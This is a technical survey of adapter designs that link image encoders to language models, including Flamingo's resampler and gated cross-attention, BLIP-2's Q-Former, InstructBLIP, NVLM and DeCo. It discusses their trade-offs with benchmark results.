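# Adapters that connect vision encoders to language models: Q-Former, projection layers and the LLaVA designs

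## The parts of a vision-language model and the job of the adapter

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, it can answer a question about the colour of a bus in a photograph. Most published vision-language models have three parts. The vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors (rows of numbers). The adapter, also called a connector or projector, converts these vectors into a form the language model can process. The language model, which has usually already been trained on text alone, then generates the answer. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides these systems in much the same way.

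The adapter is usually much smaller than the vision encoder or the language model, and in some models it is a single matrix. But everything the language model gets from the image has to pass through it, and developers have tried quite different designs. The companies behind the best-known commercial models have mostly kept their designs private, so the public evidence comes from models with published designs.

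### Text: tokens, embeddings, attention

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare one is split into several. Vocabularies have tens of thousands of entries. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) used about 37,000 for English and German together. The paper introduced the transformer, the network design behind practically all current language models.

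The network first looks up each token's row in a table of learned numbers. This row is the token's embedding, and its length is the model's width, which is 512 in the original transformer and 4096 in a typical language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights). After the lookup, the network works only with vectors, so it processes any vector of the right length in the same way, even one that didn't come from the table. Most adapters rely on this. A vector that comes from an image and enters the network this way is called a visual token.

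The model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens: p(t₁) · p(t₂ | t₁) · p(t₃ | t₁, t₂) and so on. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that really came next. To write, the system picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. When an image is added, each factor becomes p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁, v), where v stands for the visual tokens. The formula allows v to have no effect on the prediction. For example, "yellow" is a good guess after "the colour of the banana is", even with no image. A model can score respectably on many visual questions by relying on its language prior, meaning the probabilities it would assign to answers without the image.

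Attention lets the vectors in a sequence affect one another. An attention layer multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. For each position, it takes the dot product of the query with every key, divides by the square root of the key length d, and applies softmax to turn the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The output at that position is the weighted sum of the values. For all positions at once, this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence, such as text, and the keys and values come from another, such as an image. A language model also masks out later positions, since otherwise its input would include the token it has to predict.

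A transformer stacks many such layers, each followed by a small feed-forward network that processes every position separately. Vaswani and colleagues give the computation for self-attention as proportional to n² times the width, where n is the length of the sequence. Doubling the number of tokens therefore quadruples the attention computation, which matters for images because they produce long sequences.

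### Images: patches and CLIP

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed that a transformer works on images with hardly any changes. Their vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and flattens the pixels of each patch into a row of numbers. A 14×14 patch with three colour channels gives 588 numbers. A learned matrix maps this row to the transformer's width. The network then adds a position embedding, a learned vector for each place in the sequence, because attention alone carries no information about where a patch came from. It also puts an extra learned vector, usually called the class token, at the front of the sequence, and the final state of this token serves as a summary of the whole image. The "Large" version has 24 layers, 307 million parameters and a width of 1024.

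An image of H by W pixels, divided into patches of P by P pixels, gives N = HW/P² patches. ViT-L/14, a common encoder in this field, is the Large model with 14-pixel patches. It divides a 224-pixel square image into 16 patches along each side, which gives 16×16 = 256 vectors, or 257 with the summary token. A 336-pixel image gives 24×24 = 576. Making the side 1.5 times as long therefore multiplies the number of vectors by 2.25 and the attention work among them by about five. Total training time grows less, because attention is only part of the network's work. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that training LLaVA-1.5 took about twice as long at 336 pixels as at 224. But a scanned page at 1344 pixels a side, a reasonable resolution for small print, would already give 9,216 vectors.

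Many vision-language models take their image encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and used them to train two networks together, one for images and one for text. Each network produces a single vector, and both vectors have the same length. A batch of N pairs has N real pairings and N²−N wrong ones. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs (how nearly the two vectors point the same way) and lowers that of the wrong ones, so that the system learns to pick out each image's caption from all the captions in the batch, and each caption's image from all the images. With their batch size of 32,768, each step includes more than a billion wrong pairings.

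Contrastive training replaced an earlier approach, a network that predicted captions word by word. That network learned to recognise the object categories of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words occurred in the caption. Switching the simpler model to the contrastive task of matching images with captions made it another four times more efficient. Training the largest vision transformer took 12 days on 256 graphics processors. An additional pass over the data at 336 pixels produced the variant that LLaVA-1.5 later used.

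An adapter can pass on only the information in CLIP's patch vectors. CLIP's matching task compares the text with only the summary of the image, so it trains the patch vectors indirectly, through what they contribute to that summary. The last layer's outputs at the patch positions contribute nothing to it, which is probably why Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *BLIP-2*, got slightly better results when they dropped that layer and used the vectors from the one before. Radford and colleagues also found CLIP weak at counting objects in synthetic scenes and at judging the distance to the nearest car. Those tests used the single image vector, so the patch vectors may hold more information.

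### What the adapter has to do

Suppose someone wants to connect CLIP's ViT-L/14 to a language model with 7 billion parameters. The encoder produces vectors of 1024 numbers, but the language model takes vectors of 4096. The two networks also represent information in unrelated ways, so padding the encoder's vectors with zeros would not make them usable. CLIP learned to match images with text as represented by its own text encoder, which the finished model does not use, and the language model was not trained on vectors from CLIP's space. Images also add many tokens to the input. A ten-word question might come with 576 visual tokens, each of which passes through every layer of the language model, and using several images or a video multiplies that number.

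There are four main ways to deal with this. A linear projection multiplies every patch vector by one learned matrix, which has about 4.2 million weights at the widths just given. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used this method in the first LLaVA model. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) adapter also treats each vector separately, but uses two linear layers with a nonlinear function between them. A resampler has a fixed set of learned queries that attend to the patch vectors, and it returns one token per query regardless of the number of patches. DeepMind's Flamingo model uses 64 queries, and the Q-Former of BLIP-2 uses 32. The fourth method adds cross-attention layers inside the language model, so that text positions can draw on the image at several depths without adding image tokens to the sequence. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) combined this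 method with its resampler.

The first two designs change the width of the token vectors and the space they lie in, but not the number of tokens. A resampler also changes the number of tokens, which risks losing image information needed to answer the question.

### Why builders freeze the pretrained parts

Freezing a network means leaving its weights unchanged during a stage of training. One reason to do this is to save computation and memory. The training software has to compute and store updates only for the weights that change, which may be a hundredth of the total or less. The saving is partial because the error signal still has to pass back through the language model to reach the adapter.

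The other reason is catastrophic forgetting: a network that trains on a new task can lose what it learned from the old one. Image captions are short and plain, and a language model trained on millions of them may get worse at everything else. Li and colleagues give both reasons for freezing the encoder and the language model in BLIP-2. They also note a drawback, that a frozen language model cannot adapt to images, so the adapter has to do all of the adapting.

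*Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli et al., 2021) describes Frozen, an early and very simple version of the idea. The researchers kept a 7-billion-parameter language model fixed and trained an image encoder from scratch on captions, passing the error signal back through the language model. The encoder output two visual tokens, so the encoder and adapter were one network. On VQAv2, a test of questions about photographs, Frozen scored 29.5% without any training on the task. The score fell to 24.0% when the researchers also trained the language model's weights. A version given no image scored 26.2%, so the image added only about three points.

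Alayrac and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the smallest Flamingo model, with 3 billion parameters. Their overall score divides the result on each of five image and video benchmarks by the best published result, then averages the five ratios. The score was 70.7 with the language model frozen, 62.7 with the same language model fine-tuned, and 57.8 with one trained from scratch. Fine-tuning also made each training step about 40% longer. It lowered accuracy on OK-VQA, where the questions call for outside knowledge, from 42.1% to 33.7%, but slightly improved video captioning on the VATEX benchmark. This is roughly what one would expect if the model was losing knowledge it had from text, and Alayrac and colleagues call it forgetting. However, all five benchmarks involve images or video, and none measures text ability directly.

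This evidence comes from short training runs on a small model in 2022, and it did not settle the matter. Liu and colleagues froze the language model only in LLaVA's first stage, when they trained the projection matrix alone. They compare that stage to training a "visual tokenizer" for the language model. In the second stage, they trained the matrix and the language model together and kept only the vision encoder frozen.

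### The benchmarks that recur

Comparisons of adapters lean on a handful of tests, and their scores are not all on the same scale.

- VQAv2 asks short questions about everyday photographs and scores the answers against those of ten people; many questions come with two similar images that have different answers, which makes guessing from the question alone less rewarding.
- GQA uses questions that a program generated from annotated lists of the objects in a photograph, their attributes and their relations, and many of them take more than one step to answer.
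- MME consists of yes/no questions in 14 subtasks; papers most often quote the perception part, which has a maximum of 2,000 points.
- MM-Vet has 218 questions that call for several skills at once, such as reading a price and doing a sum, and GPT-4 grades the free-form answers on a scale that comes to 0–100.
- MMBench is multiple choice; it repeats each question with the options in a different order and gives credit only if the model is right every time.
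- OCRBench tests the reading of text in images (OCR is optical character recognition), with 1,000 questions worth one point each.

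## Flamingo: new attention layers inside a frozen language model

DeepMind built Flamingo in 2022 for few-shot prompting. A user gives the model a few images, each paired with the desired answer, then a new image, and the model continues the pattern without changing its weights. A prompt can therefore contain many images with text between them. Alayrac and colleagues trained versions with 3, 9 and 80 billion parameters, each built around one of DeepMind's Chinchilla language models. They froze the language model and the image encoder and trained only the parts that connect them.

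### The Perceiver Resampler

Flamingo's image encoder is a convolutional network called NFNet-F6, which DeepMind pretrained with CLIP's contrastive method. It outputs a grid of vectors, which is flattened into one sequence. For video, the encoder processes one frame per second, and a learned embedding marks the time of each frame.

The Perceiver Resampler turns this sequence into 64 visual tokens, starting from 64 learned vectors called latents. It has six layers, each with an attention step followed by a feed-forward network. In the attention step, the queries come from the latents, while the keys and values come from the image vectors and the latents together. The latents after the last layer are the visual tokens. The resampler also turns an eight-frame video clip into 64 tokens. It has 194 million parameters in all three versions of Flamingo.

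The resampler has no spatial position embeddings. Alayrac and colleagues tried them and saw no improvement, probably because convolutional networks already encode position in their outputs.

### The gated layers

The text draws on the visual tokens through new blocks, which sit between the frozen blocks of the language model. Each new block contains a cross-attention layer and then a feed-forward layer. If y stands for the text vectors and v for the visual tokens, the block computes

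y′ = y + tanh(α₁) · CrossAttention(y, v)

y″ = y′ + tanh(α₂) · FeedForward(y′)

and passes y″ to the next frozen block. Each α is a single learned number, separate for every layer, and starts at 0. Because tanh(0) = 0, y″ equals y at the start of training. The whole network then gives exactly the same output as the original text model, even though the new layers contain random weights.

The gate doesn't stop the new layers from learning. The slope of tanh at 0 is 1, so the error signal reaches α from the first step. The weights behind the gate start to learn only after α has moved away from 0, because they get no signal before then. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the gates opened quickly at all depths.

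When a prompt has several images, each text position attends only to the last image before it. Information about earlier images can reach that position only through the language model's self-attention, by way of the text that followed them. This restriction raised the small model's overall score, described earlier, to 70.7, from 63.5 when text could attend to all previous images. It also let Alayrac and colleagues train with at most five images per web page and then prompt the model with 32.

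With 32 examples in the prompt, the largest Flamingo beat the best fine-tuned systems on six of 16 benchmarks. It scored 67.6% on VQAv2, and 82.0% after fine-tuning on it. It was weaker on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, scoring 37.9% with 32 examples against 54.7% for the best fine-tuned system.

### Which parts mattered

Alayrac and colleagues tested the design by changing one thing at a time in the 3-billion-parameter model, with shorter training runs and four examples in each prompt.

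| Change to Flamingo-3B | Overall score |
|---|---|
| None | 70.7 |
| New blocks at every fourth language-model block instead of every one | 68.8 |
| Plain transformer in place of the resampler | 66.7 |
| MLP in place of the resampler | 66.6 |
| No tanh gate | 66.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 as image encoder | 64.9 |
| Pretrained language model fine-tuned | 62.7 |
| No image-caption pairs in training | 60.9 |
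| A single new block, in the middle | 59.8 |
| No interleaved web pages in training | 53.4 |

Small differences between these scores don't mean much. Adding a block at every second position gave a score of 68.2, slightly lower than adding one at every fourth, and Alayrac and colleagues published no error bars.

The MLP in this comparison differed from the simple adapters that LLaVA later used, so the result is not direct evidence against them. The comparison fixed the whole model at 3.2 billion parameters, which made the MLP far larger than a LLaVA-style one, which has about 21 million weights at the widths given earlier. Its output also went to the cross-attention layers rather than to the input of the language model. Most of the gap came from captioning. On COCO, a set of captioned photographs, the score fell from 86.5 to 78.6, while accuracy on OK-VQA stayed at about 42% and accuracy on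 VQAv2 fell by only one point. LLaVA-UHD v4 later compared resamplers and MLPs under more equal conditions.

The biggest loss came from removing part of Flamingo's training data, 43 million web pages that kept images and text in their original order. Without them, the COCO score dropped to 54.1, though VQAv2 fell only from 55.8% to 52.7%. A prompt with four worked examples resembles a page with several images and captions, so some of this loss may come from lack of training on that format rather than poorer use of images.

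Alayrac and colleagues also tried to prevent forgetting by training the language model along with the new layers while mixing in its original training text. This version scored 68.6, better than plain fine-tuning but below the frozen version, and required much more computation.

### What the design saves and what it costs

Each image takes up only a short marker in Flamingo's text sequence. DeepMind had trained the language model on sequences of 2,048 tokens. If Flamingo had put its visual tokens into the text, 32 images at 64 tokens each would have filled that length and left no room for words.

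Flamingo also leaves the language model's answers to text-only prompts unchanged, because with the gates closed the system is the original model. The frozen model keeps its faults too, which Alayrac and colleagues suspect contribute to occasional ungrounded guesses.

Flamingo's new layers add many parameters. The 80-billion-parameter version has 10.2 billion to train, 10 billion in the new blocks and 0.2 billion in the resampler, while a linear projection has a few million. Each new block is roughly as big as a language-model block, so the number of added parameters grows with the language model. *Building and better understanding vision-language models*, a 2024 paper on Idefics3, estimates that one new block per four existing ones adds about a quarter of the language model's size. Flamingo's largest version has one per seven, which adds about a seventh of its 70-billion-parameter language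 model, or 10 billion. Dai, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *NVLM* that Meta added about 100 billion parameters to its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 this way.

### Cross-attention against token input

Most later models put visual tokens directly into the text sequence. For a while, it was hard to tell whether this worked better than Flamingo's added attention layers. IDEFICS, an open reproduction of Flamingo with 80 billion parameters, seemed to answer questions about images less accurately than the much smaller LLaVA-1.5, but the two had different language models and training data.

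*What matters when building vision-language models?* (Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled comparison of cross-attention and token input, which Hugging Face ran while designing Idefics2, the successor to its IDEFICS model. The comparison used the average score on VQAv2, TextVQA, OK-VQA and COCO, with four examples per prompt. With the pretrained networks frozen, cross-attention scored 66.7 and token input scored 60.3. The researchers then adapted the pretrained networks with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a product of two thin trainable matrices to each frozen weight matrix. Cross-attention barely improved, to 67.3, but token input rose to 69.5. The paper's text gives token input's gain as 12.9 points, but the scores in its table differ by 9.2.

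Whether cross-attention or token input performs better depends on whether the language model is frozen. When it is, only the adapter can learn, and Flamingo's new layers have far more capacity than a small adapter. In the frozen comparison, cross-attention had about 2 billion trainable parameters and token input about 0.7 billion, so cross-attention's lead may partly reflect its size. When the language model can also be trained, its own layers can learn to use the image, and the new layers add less. LoRA was also necessary because training all the weights of the token-input model directly made the loss diverge.

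Dai and colleagues at NVIDIA made the comparison at a larger scale, using three models with the same 72-billion-parameter language model, image encoder and training data. NVLM-D puts all visual tokens in the text sequence, NVLM-X uses gated cross-attention, and NVLM-H combines the two. The encoder processes a large image as up to six square tiles plus a thumbnail of the whole. In NVLM-H, the thumbnail enters the text sequence as tokens and the tiles go through cross-attention. All three language models were trainable in the second stage. The speeds below come from smaller, 34-billion-parameter versions.

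| | Token input (NVLM-D) | Cross-attention (NVLM-X) | Hybrid (NVLM-H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training speed, samples per second | 28.8 | 50.6 | 36.2 |
| VQAv2 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| MMMU (college-level problems with images) | 59.7 | 57.4 | 60.2 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 86.0 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 92.6 | 82.9 | 83.1 |
| OCRBench | 853 | 828 | 831 |

The designs perform about equally on ordinary photographs, and cross-attention trains about 75% faster. The cross-attention design uses a text sequence of 1,024 positions, while NVLM-D needs 2,816 to fit the visual tokens. But cross-attention scores almost ten points lower on documents. The hybrid does no better there, which suggests that the problem is how the detailed tiles reach the language model.

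NVLM-X has no resampler, because Dai and colleagues found that it hurt the reading of dense text. They trained a small Flamingo model on 30,000 document samples for many epochs to see whether it could at least memorise them. The training loss stayed at around 0.4 with the resampler but fell to zero when it was removed. They attribute this to the latents mixing vectors from different places in the image, which makes it hard for later layers to recover the layout. In contrast, Laurençon and colleagues had found that a resampler with 64 outputs raised the token-input score from 51.8 to 60.3 with frozen networks, though only one of their four benchmarks tested reading and their training runs were short.

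NVIDIA's results also weaken the case for freezing. Freezing the language model in NVLM-X cut its OCRBench score from 828 to 722 and its DocVQA score from 82.9 to 76.4, though its VQAv2 score didn't change. Dai and colleagues protected text ability by adding good text-only data to the second training stage. On four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, all three models then scored higher than the original language model, by 2.5 to 4.3 points on average. Other open models with trainable language models lost six or seven points on the same tests.

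### Later models with cross-attention

The best-known successor is Llama 3.2 Vision, which Meta released in 2024 in versions with 11 billion and 90 billion parameters. Its adapter is a series of cross-attention layers. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained the adapter for its Llama 3 vision models first with the pretrained language model and then with the instruction-tuned version, keeping the language model frozen to preserve its text ability. Meta could swap the language model because the adapter sits in separate layers.

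These models read documents well, even though they use cross-attention with a frozen language model. The version built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 92.2 on DocVQA, about the same as NVLM-D and far above NVIDIA's frozen NVLM-X. The gap with NVLM-X may be partly because Meta also trained the image encoder, which NVIDIA kept frozen. The training data also differed.

By late 2025 few new models used Flamingo's cross-attention design. In *CASA*, Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) name mPLUG-Owl3, StreamChat and EVLM as recent examples and argue that old training recipes explain much of their poor performance. They trained a 2-billion-parameter language model, without freezing it, on the same data in two ways: with cross-attention and with image tokens inserted into its input. Cross-attention scored about 1.5 points lower on average over nine benchmarks. The gap was larger for charts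 (75.9 against 80.0) and infographics (51.8 against 55.3), but cross-attention was slightly ahead on GQA and on science diagrams.

They also tested how much a resampler lowers a token-input model's scores. With a Q-Former that cut 1,156 visual tokens to 32, the average score on documents and charts fell from 74.2 to 56.0, while the average on general questions fell only from 60.6 to 56.9. This fits both earlier results, since a few dozen tokens are nearly enough for questions about a photograph but not for a page of small print.

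Böhle and colleagues then converted an existing token-input model, Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters, by training new cross-attention layers and the last four blocks of its image encoder while keeping the rest frozen. The converted model, which Kyutai has released, scored 6.8% lower on average. By far the largest loss was on infographics, where the score fell from 75.1 to 57.4.

It is intended for live video, where a token-input model accumulates visual tokens with every frame. In a simulated stream with the 2-billion-parameter model, cross-attention processed 6.8 frames per second, compared with 1.2 for token input, and used about a fifth of the memory. As in Flamingo, the text attends only to the latest image, so any information the model retains from earlier frames has to be in the text sequence, mostly in the marker token that follows each frame.

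## BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP: the Q-Former

The largest Flamingo model used 10.2 billion new parameters to connect an image encoder to a frozen language model. BLIP-2, which Salesforce Research published in early 2023, used an adapter with 188 million parameters, called the Querying Transformer or Q-Former. The Q-Former is a resampler like Flamingo's, but Li and colleagues first trained it on images and captions without a language model, then connected one.

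### Inside the Q-Former

The Q-Former started as a copy of BERT-base, a 12-layer text transformer from Google. Li and colleagues kept BERT's weights and added a randomly initialized cross-attention layer to every second block. The input is 32 learned vectors of width 768, called queries, which are included in the Q-Former's 188 million parameters. In every block the queries attend to one another, and in every second block they also attend to the vectors from the frozen image encoder. Each query therefore combines information from many image patches, in a way that can depend on what the other queries already contain.

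The Q-Former also processes captions. Caption tokens go through the same self-attention layers as the queries but skip the cross-attention, so they can receive image information only through the queries. An attention mask sets which queries and caption tokens each position can attend to. The first stage of training combines three tasks, each with its own mask.

### The first stage: three tasks with captions

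The contrastive task works much like CLIP's. Its mask keeps the queries and the caption from attending to each other, since otherwise the queries could copy the caption they have to match. The system compares the text side's single summary vector with each of the 32 query outputs and uses the highest similarity as the score for the pair. The queries have to capture whatever distinguishes this image's caption from the rest, but only one of them needs to match it well.

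In the second task, image-grounded text generation, the Q-Former produces the caption token by token. The queries can attend to each other but not to the caption, while each caption token can attend to all the queries and to the tokens before it. The caption tokens get information about the image only through the 32 queries, so the queries need to cover the whole caption and not just its most distinctive part. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the Q-Former for image-text retrieval on COCO with and without this task. The right caption came first for 85.4% of images with the task and 84.5% without it. The right image came first for 68.3% of captions with the task and 67.2% without it.

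The third task, matching, is to decide whether a caption belongs to an image. Here the mask lets all queries and caption tokens attend to each other. A small classifier scores each of the 32 query outputs, and the average is the matching score. Li and colleagues chose wrong captions that were hard to tell from the right one, which pushes the queries to capture finer detail. For a photograph of a dog on a red sofa, for example, a caption about a dog on a blue sofa is a more useful wrong answer than one about a ship.

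The training set had 129 million images, 115 million of them from LAION, a collection of web images with accompanying text. Web captions are often poor, so Li and colleagues used an earlier captioning model to generate ten more captions for each web image. They then ranked all eleven by CLIP similarity to the image and kept the best two. All three tasks train the queries to extract information that appears in captions, with no direct reward for keeping details that the captions leave out.

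### The second stage: a frozen language model

In the second stage, a linear layer maps the 32 outputs from width 768 to the width of the language model. The resulting visual tokens go before the text embeddings. Training updates only the Q-Former and the linear layer. OPT, a family of ordinary text-predicting models from Meta, generates the caption after the visual tokens. FlanT5, a family of Google models trained to follow instructions, has a separate encoder and decoder. The encoder receives the visual tokens and the first part of the caption, and the decoder generates the rest.

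About 107 million parameters train at this point. Most of the difference from 188 million is probably because the Q-Former's text side is no longer used. For the largest model, both stages together took less than nine days on a single machine with 16 GPUs.

### How narrow the bottleneck is

For a 224-pixel image, CLIP's ViT-L/14 produces 257 vectors of 1024 numbers each, or 263,168 in total. The Q-Former returns 32 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 24,576 in total, about 10.7 times fewer. The linear layer then makes these vectors wider, but it can't restore lost information.

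The Q-Former's output stays the same size whatever the image resolution. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned BLIP-2 on VQAv2, they raised the resolution to 490 pixels a side. With 14-pixel patches, the image encoder then produces 1,226 vectors, but the Q-Former still returned 32. A sharper image can improve what each token contains, but a detailed image, such as a page of text, gets no more tokens than a simple one.

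Li and colleagues saw the bottleneck as an advantage because it passes on the most useful information and removes what is irrelevant, leaving less for the frozen language model to process. In BLIP-2's standard form, however, the Q-Former selects this information without access to the user's question.

### What BLIP-2 achieved

With no examples in the prompt, BLIP-2 scored 65.0% on VQAv2 without training on its questions, compared with 56.3% for the largest Flamingo. BLIP-2 had 54 times fewer trainable parameters, or about 94 times fewer counting only those trained in the second stage.

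| Model | Language model | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo-9B | Chinchilla, 7B | 51.8 | 44.7 |
| Flamingo-80B | Chinchilla, 70B | 56.3 | 50.6 |
| BLIP-2 | OPT, 6.7B | 52.6 | 36.4 |
| BLIP-2 | FlanT5-XL, 3B | 63.0 | 40.7 |
| BLIP-2 | FlanT5-XXL, 11B | 65.0 | 45.9 |

The comparison somewhat overstates the adapter's contribution. With OPT, the same design does worse than Flamingo-80B, and replacing OPT with a FlanT5 half its size adds over ten points. Much of BLIP-2's lead must come from using a language model that could already give short answers to questions. On OK-VQA, Flamingo-80B still does better, and Li and colleagues suggest that this is because its much larger language model contains more knowledge.

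Without the first stage, the Q-Former had to learn from the language model's error signal alone, as Flamingo's resampler does, and accuracy on VQAv2 was far lower with both language models. With OPT, accuracy fell steadily during training. OPT's weights were frozen, so the decline must have come from the vectors it received, although Li and colleagues call it catastrophic forgetting. Flamingo may have managed without such a stage because its new layers gave it far more trainable parameters.

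Flamingo was built to learn from worked examples in the prompt, but adding them did not improve BLIP-2's answers on VQAv2. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which every sample has one image and one caption, so the model never had to relate several pairs. That fits with Flamingo's results, which fell sharply when its developers removed interleaved web pages from the training data. BLIP-2 also inherits the faults of its frozen language model, including social biases.

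### InstructBLIP: the queries also get the question

*InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) feeds the user's instruction into the Q-Former together with the queries, and the two interact through the self-attention layers. The queries can therefore attend to different image patches when the question is about the colour of a bus than when it is about the number of passengers. BLIP-2 had already given the Q-Former the question when fine-tuned on VQAv2, but InstructBLIP gives it the instruction for every task. The language model still receives the instruction as text.

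Dai and colleagues started from trained BLIP-2 models and trained only the Q-Former, keeping the image encoder and language model frozen. They collected 26 public datasets in 11 categories and wrote 10 to 15 instruction templates for each task. They trained on 13 of the datasets and tested on the other 13, keeping four categories, such as video question answering, out of training entirely. Because the datasets differ greatly in size, they sampled each one with probability proportional to the square root of its size, with some adjustments by hand.

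To measure the effect of the change, they trained versions whose Q-Former did not receive the instruction. These are some of the results on datasets outside the training set:

| Dataset | FlanT5-XL: with / without | Vicuna-7B: with / without |
|---|---|---|
| GQA | 48.4 / 45.9 | 49.2 / 48.2 |
| ScienceQA (school science, with images) | 70.4 / 63.4 | 60.5 / 55.2 |
| VizWiz (photographs by blind people) | 32.7 / 25.1 | 34.5 / 32.4 |
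| iVQA (video) | 53.1 / 47.5 | 52.2 / 36.8 |

Giving the Q-Former the instruction clearly helps, but more on some tasks than others. For video, InstructBLIP takes four frames, runs each through the Q-Former separately and joins the results, which gives 128 visual tokens, or 32 per frame. With so few tokens per frame, the instruction probably helps a lot by guiding which features the Q-Former extracts.

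InstructBLIP beat BLIP-2 on nearly all the test datasets. Dai and colleagues claim the best result on all thirteen, but in their table BLIP-2 with FlanT5-XXL is ahead on VSR, a test of spatial relations, by 68.2 to 65.6. The wording of the training data mattered as well as the architecture. A model trained on the same datasets without natural-language instructions did about as well as InstructBLIP on those datasets, but no better than BLIP-2 on new ones. Because many of the datasets have very short answers, Dai and colleagues put words like "briefly" into some instruction templates so that the model wouldn't learn to be brief all the time. The LLaVA-1.5 paper later reported that InstructBLIP still struggled with long answers.

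Garg and Bas (2023), in *On the Performance of Multimodal Language Models*, got a less favourable result when they added a Q-Former to a LLaVA model and trained it together with the language model. Giving the Q-Former the instruction helped slightly on two tests with fixed answer options, but it did not help with open-ended questions (79.6 with it, 80.2 without), and the NoCaps captioning score fell from 75.5 to 48.2. They argue that a description needs all the information in the image, so keeping only what is relevant to the instruction makes the description worse.

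The two results may be compatible. InstructBLIP's language model was frozen, so only the Q-Former could learn which image details matter for a question. In Garg and Bas's experiment, the language model could learn this too. Conversations also complicate InstructBLIP's method, because each new question needs different visual tokens. When Garg and Bas put the questions from all turns of a conversation into the Q-Former at once, the open-ended score dropped to 77.8, and they had to split the conversations into separate samples.

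### MiniGPT-4: almost everything frozen

*MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) connects BLIP-2's image encoder and already trained Q-Former to Vicuna, a chat model based on Meta's LLaMA. It keeps all three frozen and trains only the single linear layer that links the Q-Former to Vicuna. The first round of training used about 5 million image-caption pairs and took ten hours on four graphics processors.

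The resulting model often repeated itself or broke off mid-sentence. Zhu and colleagues had it describe 5,000 images, used ChatGPT to fix the descriptions, checked them by hand and kept about 3,500. Seven minutes of further training on these cut the failure rate for detailed descriptions from 35% to 2%. The linear layer probably learned to restore Vicuna's usual way of writing, since seven minutes seems too short to learn much about images.

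In a test of 100 requests for things like recipes, poems and explanations of memes, human judges accepted 65 of MiniGPT-4's answers and 5 of BLIP-2's. BLIP-2 did better on conventional benchmarks, scoring 42.4 against MiniGPT-4's 32.2 on GQA, and 80.2 against 58.2 on A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice test that requires outside knowledge. MiniGPT-4's success with the 100 requests came mainly from Vicuna's writing ability, as Zhu and colleagues argue. BLIP-2 still wrote short answers after training on the same 3,500 descriptions as MiniGPT-4.

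Zhu and colleagues also removed the Q-Former and fed the encoder's vectors to Vicuna through the linear layer alone. The GQA score rose slightly to 33.4 and the A-OKVQA score fell slightly to 56.9, so the Q-Former did not seem critical. The result could also favour the Q-Former, since it did about as well with 32 tokens as the linear layer alone did with roughly 250. But all of these scores are low, and a model that makes poor use of the image is not a sensitive test of what visual information the adapter loses. Training the Q-Former along with the linear layer gave worse results (28.0 on GQA), which they attributed to their small training set.

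### The case against the Q-Former

The most detailed criticism comes from *DeCo* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024), which uses attention weights and gradients to trace which image patches influenced a generated description. It multiplies a map from words to visual tokens by a map from visual tokens to patches, giving a map from words to patches. The paper does this for models that differ only in the adapter.

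Many of the Q-Former's queries were near-duplicates that responded to the same part of the image. In one example, the description of a photograph of several remote controls mentioned purple and red buttons. The model with plain linear layers linked these words to the right remote, but the one with the Q-Former did not, because none of its 64 tokens had preserved the colours. Yao and colleagues call the underlying problem "double abstraction". The Q-Former first reduces the patches to concepts such as objects and backgrounds, and the language model then has to extract what it needs from those concepts. The language model could do both steps itself from the patches, but it can't recover anything the Q-Former drops.

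DeCo, an alternative to the Q-Former, arranges the 576 patch vectors in their 24×24 grid, averages each 2×2 block, and sends the resulting 144 vectors through a linear projection. It does not select among the patches, and the averaging has no parameters to train. The DeCo paper compared this method with a Q-Former that also returned 144 tokens, using LLaVA-1.5's training data and a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna with LoRA.

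| Adapter | Tokens | VQAv2 | TextVQA | RefCOCO | Spatial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layers, no compression | 576 | 74.9 | 58.4 | 46.9 | 56.4 |
| Averaging (DeCo) | 144 | 74.0 | 56.2 | 43.4 | 56.0 |
| Q-Former | 144 | 65.6 | 50.7 | 15.1 | 40.9 |

RefCOCO tests whether a model can give the coordinates of an object described by a phrase, and the Q-Former does very poorly on it. Averaging keeps the tokens in image order, so each token always comes from the same place, while a Q-Former token can contain information from anywhere in the image and its training doesn't require it to record where. The last column averages six spatial tasks, one of which counts for more than the others because it is scored out of 200. Without that task, the gap falls from 15 points to about 9.

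Yao and colleagues tested a smaller Q-Former than BLIP-2's original, with only two layers, initialised from BLIP-2's weights. They trained it on 558,000 image-text pairs before instruction tuning, while BLIP-2 used 129 million images. They acknowledge that their result applies when training resources are limited, and that the choice of adapter may hardly matter with plenty of data. They also expect averaging to do worse than a Q-Former when compression is much stronger, because it blurs together the contents of each block. With 32 tokens, each token would represent 18 patches.

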